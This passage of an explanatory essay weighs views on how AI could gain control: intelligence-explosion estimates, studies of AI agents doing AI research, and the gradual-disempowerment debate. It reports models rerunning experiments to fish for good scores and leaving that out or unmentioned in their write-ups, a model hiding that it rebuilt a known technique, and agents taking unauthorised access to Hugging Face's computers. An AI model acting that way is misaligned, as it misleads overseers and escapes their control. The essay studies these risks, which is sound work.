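The endless series is impossible, since no software can become infinitely efficient. As researchers used up the good ideas, *r* would fall and the explosion would eventually end. The model can't show whether that would happen before or after superintelligence. Efficiency is also different from intelligence. A thousand times as many copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that a better researcher would have, although a developer could also use the extra efficiency to train a more capable model.

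The most important omission is that researchers need chips to run experiments as well as ideas to test. If a third of a typical project's time goes to waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast AI researchers would finish it only three times as fast. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and testing them properly may take a large share of a company's computing power, however clever the researchers are.

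The model also leaves out the purchase of new chips, which would speed up progress, and it starts only once AI does all the research. Until then, people still do some of the work, and their number doesn't double every six months.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured *r* for a company whose research is fully automated, because no such company exists. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research nonprofit Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They concluded that full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years of progress. Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated *r* from the history of several kinds of software. They got a value somewhat below 1 for computer chess and above 1 for computer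 vision, with wide margins of error.

If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 15 months with an *r* of 3.6 and nearly 9,000 years with an *r* of 0.4, so these estimates don't rule out much. They also apply to people working with a growing number of chips, and *r* could be quite different for AI researchers who grew in number while the number of chips stayed the same.

### How well AI does AI research

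Whether AI can do the research at all is easier to test. AI sometimes beats the best people on narrow tasks with a score to improve. The LessWrong post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI method, TTT-Discover, that rewrote a small program used by the protein-prediction system AlphaFold and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". The post also describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut the time by 21%. Tuning a program and inventing a training method can produce similar gains in score, but other researchers can build much more on a new method.

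Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent such a method by giving models a problem that people had recently solved. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to devise a new technique for post-training, the later part of training that improves a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet connection. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had developed and neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

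On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 barely mentioned them. A company that used these models as researchers would have to check everything they reported, which would use up much of the time they saved.

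While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of that technique, without disclosing that it had done so. Fable 5.1 tried the technique and abandoned it after several bad results. No model matched the original paper's result, even when it had memorized the answer or been given it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

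In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. They asked the agents to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credits for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a conference's scale from 1 to 6. One of the agents' papers scored 2 and the other 1, and both scores meant rejection.

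The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the graders. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human researchers had tried. But they dropped their best ideas after quick, weak tests, and one agent that had planned to explore for 42 hours settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, for many of the same reasons that the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started over, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

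A second set-up, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. The study covers only two papers, and its graders could have been biased because they knew that AI had written the work and had their own ways of answering the questions. The scores are low enough, though, that a small bias would not change the conclusion. A more serious problem, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier progress depends on this sort of open-ended research. If most progress comes from steadily improving things that developers can measure, agents with poor judgment but excellent engineering skills could speed it up a great deal.

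### Whether AI has sped up the leading companies

AI companies know more than outsiders about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and they disagree. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speedup in the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

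The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to say the opposite. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term to mean that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI improves itself without scientists.

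AI could be a major factor in a company's research gains without making them come any faster. If good ideas are getting harder to find, the company needs more research effort each year just to keep improving at the same rate, and AI might be supplying much of that extra effort. The company would then depend heavily on AI for its research and still be nowhere near an intelligence explosion.

The evidence from Anthropic suggests a faster pace. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, had unusual access to the company in October, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent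 further acceleration. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that its publication could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If AI doubled the pace of research but didn't raise it further, ten years of progress would still take five years. The early stage would end as abruptly as Bostrom feared only if the pace kept rising.

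It's hard to believe that Google DeepMind's researchers get almost nothing from tools that doubled Anthropic's pace, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the two assessments measuring different things at different times. The experiments by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues are strong evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace researchers. They don't show how much those models helped the researchers who used them, so they fit either company's account.

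### Gradual progress

The main objection to Bostrom's account is that AI may never make the large leap in ability that it requires. Each new system might be only a little better than the last. By the time any system was far more intelligent than humans, people would have had years of practice with systems almost as intelligent, and could use those systems for defence. No single step would then give one AI a decisive strategic advantage.

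Progress on one widely cited measure has been fairly smooth. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts this length at about 30 seconds for the best models of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The length doubled more than ten times in about four years without putting any AI system in a position to overpower everyone else.

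Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the early days of GPT-4, argues that the period in which AI modestly exceeds people will be messy and will last years, if not decades. AI would master the tasks of AI development one after another, perhaps reaching the most complex and novel ones last. Even a million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. The essay's description of AI's abilities is badly out of date, but the order it predicted has held up fairly well. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had mastered the engineering but not yet the judgment.

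Whether a leader could pull away also depends on *r*. Suppose two developers have the same number of chips and AI doing all their research, but one starts six months earlier. When the follower starts, the leader has completed its first six-month doubling and is twice as efficient. A year later, the leader is about 12 times as efficient as the follower if *r* is 2, but its advantage has shrunk to about 1.7 times if *r* is 0.8. Amadori and colleagues describe people who believe that once AI does the research, any gap "could only grow over time". In this model, that is true only when *r* is above 1 and the follower can't steal, copy or buy what the leader has learned.

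Even a twelvefold advantage in software might not be enough to dominate anyone. A competitor with worse software could own more chips, and governments would still have their armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AI as capable as the best people at everything could completely dominate the others. They still think AI could take over at several stages, including long after such systems first appear. Gradual progress makes it less likely that one system suddenly takes control, but people could still lose control slowly, or to many systems at once.

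### Thresholds within smooth progress

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that progress looks smooth on some measures, but say that gradual change can have sudden effects. Their example is a pile of uranium, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more on average, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Someone adding uranium a little at a time would see nothing remarkable until the pile passed that threshold.

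Yudkowsky and Soares also use the example of the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. It grew gradually over millions of years, and at some point humans became able to go to the moon. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so they argue that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. The missing piece might be better long-term memory or something no one has thought of.

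The brain example is weaker than it looks. By the page's own figures, leading models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, many times the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's. They became much more useful without suddenly surpassing people by a wide margin. The threshold may lie at a larger size, or size may be the wrong thing to compare. Human ancestors also had to develop language and science themselves, while AI systems learn both from what people have written, so one of the biggest jumps in human history may have no equivalent for AI.

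The uranium example is closer to the model of AI research, since doublings get slower when *r* is below 1 and faster when it is above 1. Smooth progress can therefore include a threshold, but people might still have years between crossing it and reaching superintelligence. With an *r* of 1.1 and a first doubling of six months, the whole series of doublings would take about eight years. For the series to finish within months, *r* would have to be well above 1, or the first doubling would have to be much shorter.

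Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for human extinction requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. They think a fast intelligence explosion is "decently likely", but their argument doesn't depend on one. Speed matters to them because it determines how long people can safely wait before acting.

### What would show how long the early stage will last

The most useful measurement would be of *r* inside the companies. This would require each company to have records of how much research its people and agents did, how many chips they used, and how much more efficient its software became. The companies probably have most of these records already. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that outsiders can see this kind of evidence, but redactions kept nearly everyone else from judging it.

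A company could test how much a shortage of chips slows research by giving the same problem to a group of 100 agents and a group of 10,000, with the same number of chips for each group's experiments. If the larger group finished only slightly sooner, extra AI researchers would be of little use without extra hardware, and the early stage would last roughly as long as it takes to build data centres. If it finished many times sooner, the gradual view would lose its main reason for expecting slow progress.

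Knowing which parts of the work still need people would also help, because the slowest part limits the whole. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. If repeated ratings showed most tasks at 5 and a few still at 1, research might still move at the speed of the people doing those few tasks. Tests of whole projects would have to use new unpublished papers each time, since models soon learn the old answers, as GPT-6 Astra did.

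Evidence of an explosion should eventually appear in the abilities of new models, but it might appear late. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Mowshowitz cites this index for the doubled pace at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that its method for detecting an acceleration looks for a single date on which progress sped up, whereas a real acceleration might build up continuously. A company might also keep its best models private for months, and an index of public models would miss them.

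Google DeepMind has set thresholds for how far AI automates and accelerates its research, and its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists neither as reached. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, puts the chance that the company reports crossing one by the end of 2027 at about 30%. The pace of progress at Anthropic would provide evidence sooner. If METR checked again in a year and found capabilities still advancing at twice the old rate, AI would look like a powerful tool that had sped up research once. If they were advancing at four or five times the old rate on about the same number of chips, that would be good evidence that each doubling was taking less time.

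## The case that AI gains power only as people hand it over

However clever an AI system becomes, it can't approve a loan, arrest anyone or command an army without the authority or access to do so. Some researchers conclude that AI's power will depend mainly on how people use it, but they disagree about where this leads. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to hand over authority slowly and stay in control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors fear that people will hand over a little more each year, usually for a good reason, until they can't take it back.

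### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the progress of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns the methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and society adapts to them, which can require new laws and new ways of organising work. Slides by Narayanan with the same title use programming as an example. Language models led to code editors with AI built in, which some people now use to make simple apps. The last stage might be extremely personalised software.

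Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to be safe enough to drive on roads before it could collect the data that improved the next one. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra divides this delay into two parts: developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions, and people may not want to have it tested on them.

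A product that does well in tests can also fail in practice. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

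Experiences like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the technology behind today's chatbots. Even where safety matters less, an organisation has to change its routines before it gets much out of a new technology, as factory owners discovered with electricity.

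### Why a capable system might have little power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and they accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to make sure it has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

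They suggest borrowing methods from other kinds of engineering. An organisation can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because either the person would end up approving actions without really checking them or the organisation would lose business to a less careful competitor. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

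They also think a dangerous system would fail early, because a system has to do well at minor jobs before people trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument is reassuring about systems that misunderstand their instructions, but much less so about Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well to win trust. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can inspect a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to catch it lying. They may be right, but safety would then depend on developers detecting the deception.

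Another difficulty is that a system may gain access that nobody gave it. The agents in the July incident got into Hugging Face's computers although Hugging Face had never decided to adopt them. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about human attackers in a May 2026 essay on government intervention. They say slow adoption explains why jobs change slowly, but a criminal can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company. Against criminals they rely on resilience, including better security for hospitals, schools and power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

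An AI system acting for itself could skip slow adoption in the same way. Slow institutions therefore limit how much power people will give AI, but how much it could take depends on how well people defend their computers. The normal-technology view depends on both institutions and computer defenses limiting AI's power, and most of its historical evidence is about institutions.

### Whether the fastest adopters matter most

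*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecasts, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants to buy a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, spend millions and train its staff, but a doctor there can describe a patient to ChatGPT right away without asking anyone. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

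They also think that only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly for it to become powerful. The companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year before anything similar happens in the AI 2027 scenario.

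Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with a guide to their position in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. They say "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them will take years to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

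One survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while another found that 12% asked chatbots about diagnoses. The gap is probably due to different questions, since a clinical decision could be as small as checking a drug's dose. Neither figure shows that doctors let AI decide for them. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion and then makes up her own mind is influenced by it but still has authority over the decision.

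The two sides also disagree about whether an AI system that was intelligent enough could remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Alexander and co-authors expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and think a superintelligence could, for example, persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. They also doubt that learning from the real world has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager wouldn't need two decades on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's technical design doesn't remove external limits, such as laws. In a footnote, though, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

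Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be far better at most things than people who have AI to help them. They predict, for example, that AI won't forecast elections much better than trained teams, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why current human skill should be the limit, since forecasters have improved several times since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant that human skill was fixed, since people improve as their tools do. But this comparison is reassuring only if the tools serve the people using them. A government would get very little useful help from advisory systems that shared the aims of the system it was trying to control.

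*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case about the economy as a whole, but for the question of control, the average firm matters less than a few very powerful institutions. If an army handed its weapons to AI, hospitals' continued use of older statistical methods would do little to reduce the danger. Their essay explicitly leaves out military AI, one of the areas where early adoption could be most dangerous, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

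### Losing control without a seizure of power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) and thought a sudden takeover was unlikely. In this scenario, AI would make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which is often only roughly what they want. A company might raise its reported profits, or a police force lower its recorded crime, while life got worse in ways nobody measured.

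*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to explain why societies serve people. People influence society by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper suggests that society's dependence on them may matter more. Economies, governments and cultures have always needed people to function, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI could do nearly everything people do, this pressure would fade, even if no AI system ever planned to take over.

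Consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Firms pay people because they need their work, and make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, most of the income would no longer go to workers. A firm that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose to a faster rival that didn't. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, perhaps years before it could.

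People could be handing power to AI even while wages rise. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow as AI takes over some tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Wages then collapse before AI can do every task.

People could even grow richer while losing influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems direct 1%, and that human-directed spending grows by 2% a year while AI-directed spending grows by 30%.

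| Years from the start | Growth in spending directed by people | Share of all spending directed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99% |
| 10 | 22% | 90% |
| 20 | 49% | 44% |
| 30 | 81% | 6% |

The growth rates are invented, but they show why prosperity is a poor guide to who is in control. After 30 years, people would have 81% more to spend and almost no say in the economy's goals. They could later become poorer in absolute terms if AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. At these rates, though, the shift takes decades, and anyone tracking the last column would see it coming.

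Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue. Oil-funded governments tend to answer less to their citizens because they need less from them. With AI in the police and army as well, a government could also prevent protests before they grew and stop worrying about mutinies. Elections might continue, but politicians would risk less by ignoring voters.

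The argument about culture is similar but more speculative. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an idea alive without many human followers. The paper's small example is Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Sydney did little harm, and nobody decided to preserve it, but users posted its conversations online and the character entered the training data of later models, including other companies' models. Those models can now adopt the role with a little prompting.

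Kulveit and colleagues think that using government to correct the economic harm from AI could shift the problem to the government itself. If the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. They would be secure only as long as they could keep that government honest.

### Whether people could take authority back

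The servers, factories and companies in this story all have legal owners, who could in principle take back their authority. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when an economy is growing rapidly. If he is right, a company run by AI could make its shareholders enormously rich without increasing their power. The English landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

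However, the aristocrats lost to other people, and many of them owned the wrong assets, whereas the owners of AI companies own the asset that is growing. If their systems obey them, a few people will probably control everyone else. That is alarming, but it isn't control by AI until the owners can no longer understand what the systems are doing or afford to overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise.

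Voters could also object. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that stories of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding toward disaster with little resistance. He says they include the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that might correct them. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, strike or pass laws long before it does.

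Jedlička is right that resistance matters, but it could either slow AI adoption or speed it up. A public that fears unemployment may demand limits on AI, but a government may adopt AI more quickly because it fears a rival's. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries that restrict AI could fall behind those that don't, so voters in one country might need many other countries to cooperate.

Timing seems to matter more than whether people object. A strike works only if something stops when the workers go home, and a parliament can order a ministry to switch off its AI only if someone can still do the ministry's work. While AI is an assistant, people can take authority back with some inconvenience. Once they have dismissed the staff and closed the training courses, taking it back could mean years of disruption. Once the police and army run on AI, there may be nobody to enforce an order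 to hand back authority.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they delegate the tasks that use them. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than other students on exams without it. After doctors had used AI in colonoscopies for 12 weeks, their rate of finding precancerous growths without it was 21% lower.

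Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which such losses become almost permanent. Let *H* be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* the share of the work delegated to AI. The person learns at a rate proportional to (*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) and forgets at a rate proportional to *H* × *D*. After taking all the work back (*D* = 0), a person with half the maximum skill learns at a rate proportional to 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255, while for a person with no skill the figure is 0.01, about 25 times lower. Skill that has nearly disappeared therefore hardly recovers in the model.

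But the slow recovery comes mostly from the value 0.01, which Park and colleagues assumed. In real life, complete beginners learn to read, fly and practise medicine because other people teach them. A society would be in much more trouble if it lost its teachers as well, and the model doesn't represent them separately. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries, but too much else changed in those years for the fit to show what caused the decline. The experiments are better evidence, but they concern single skills over weeks or months. Park and colleagues propose that people do about 20% of the work without AI, which would be sensible even if the model were wrong.

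### How much authority AI has now

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much authority it has. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Most of them used it only occasionally, so their use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and surely too low. Still, in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's finding that economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

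Employers evidently still need people, as the normal-technology view predicts. This isn't strong evidence against gradual disempowerment, because wages and employment could hold up well until AI can do most of the remaining work. Programming may be closer to that point than most occupations, though most changes to Google DeepMind's code still involved people.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring authority directly, for example by counting the major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, or the money it spends without supervision. Some older and simpler systems already make decisions that nobody reviews one by one, and the evidence from them is mixed on whether people can take authority back. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could check. After they apparently contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices, new rules included circuit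 breakers that halt trading. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media also work without review, and people have blamed them for many social problems, but regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is partly because it's hard to prove which harms the algorithms caused.

People seem to be better at taking back authority after a sudden, visible failure than after a slow one with many possible causes. This suggests that they would recover more easily from an AI accident than from gradual disempowerment, which would look much more like social media than like a market crash.

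War puts more pressure on people to rely on AI, and one case from 2026 is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

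Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

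A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so the speed alone doesn't show whether the reviews were careful. About 21 people working around the clock could give each target half an hour of one person's attention. It would help to know how long each review took, what the reviewers could see besides the system's recommendation, and how often they rejected it. If they almost never did, the system would have made most of the choices, even though a human formally made the final decision. Even then, commanders could have stopped using the system the next day, so the case would show strong influence rather than a takeover.

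### What this means for early control

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI system is unlikely to dominate people early on, because few institutions will rely on it and so it will have little authority. By the time many institutions rely on it, people will have had years to learn how to limit it. Their view would be much weaker if a system could take and keep access that nobody gave it, or if a few powerful institutions handed over authority much faster than the rest.

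In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI gains influence early, well before it outperforms people at nearly everything. Its influence grows whenever an official signs a report that AI wrote or a manager follows its advice on whom to hire. People lose control permanently only much later, because that requires AI that can replace them in almost every role and a society that has let it do so. By then, AI would no longer be at an early stage, either in its abilities or in how widely people used it. The early period matters in this account because people still have the skills, wages and votes to insist on keeping some of the work.

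## What counts as evidence

People who hold any of the three views can explain most of what has happened so far, so an observation is not strong evidence for a view just because it fits. It supports the view only if it is more likely when the view is right than when it is wrong. Odds are a simple way to work out how much an observation should change someone's mind.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an unfinished AI system could take control, which is odds of 1 to 9. An event that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. If the event were only half as likely if the claim is true, the odds would fall to 0.5 to 9, or about 5%. If it were equally likely either way, the odds would stay at 1 to 9, however frightening the event was.

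People rarely know these likelihoods, and two people who agree on the facts can still choose different ones. But the method makes them consider what they would have expected to see if they were wrong.

### What each view predicts

| | An unfinished system could take control | Control comes only after AI far surpasses people | AI gains power as people hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | Several, probably more serious each time | Few or none, because capable systems wait until they can win | Mostly failures at minor jobs, before people trust AI with major ones |
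| Growth of access | Systems take access that nobody gave them, and keep it | Little until ability has risen very fast | Mostly by permission, one institution at a time |
| Pace of self-improvement | Need not speed up | Speeds up sharply | May speed up, but everyday use lags behind |
| Human response | Too slow to remove a system that has spread | Too late, because nothing seemed wrong | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to fix problems as they appear, while Kulveit and colleagues expect too little resistance |

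These predictions are less precise than a table makes them look. In Karnofsky's scenario, for example, most copies behave well at first, so seeing few attempts is only weak evidence against an early takeover. The most useful observations would be a system holding on to stolen access while people tried to remove it, research doubling times that kept getting shorter, or a large institution taking authority back from AI without much trouble.

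All three views predict that AI will score higher on tests, more people will use it, companies will spend more on it and models will sometimes misbehave. News of these developments makes up much of the public argument, but it can't show which view is right. METR observed in August 2025 that people were getting better at measuring how well AI does AI research but still disagreed about what the measurements implied.

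The July incident is open to different interpretations. In September the United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief about it, the panel's first on a specific topic. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery.

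Both explanations make the incident likely, and both could be true. The panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Records of blocked escape attempts would help distinguish the two explanations. If agents rarely tested the security after companies tightened it, poor oversight would seem to be most of the problem. If they kept looking for a way out, the better security would be containing a problem that training had created.

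### The problem of silence

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has tried to take control of humans. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a capable system would be to try.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system able to take control already exists, and that such a system would have a 20% chance of trying in a given year. The chance of a year without an attempt is then 80% if the system exists and 100% if it doesn't. Observing such a year changes the odds that the system exists from 1:9 to 0.8:9, so the probability falls only to about 8%. If the system had been 90% likely to try, the probability would have fallen to about 1%.

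Five quiet years would lower the belief to 3.5%, but only if a dangerous system had an independent 20% chance of trying each year. Suppose instead that one in five dangerous systems would act in the first year and the others would wait as long as they needed to. The first quiet year would still lower the belief to 8%, but the next four would not lower it further. A long record of good behaviour is therefore much less reassuring if dangerous systems would wait.

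Someone also has to notice the attempt. If people would miss half of all attempts, a year with no observed attempts would lower the belief only to 9%. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

A year without a takeover attempt can be weak evidence of safety, but it would be strange to treat it as evidence of danger. Suppose someone puts the probability of danger at 10% and the chance of a year without an attempt at 80%, and says that such a year would raise their 10% to 12%. To be consistent, they would have to lower it to 2% if an attempt did occur, because 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. Hardly anyone would worry less after an attempted takeover, and someone who would worry more whether or not one occurred should already be more worried.

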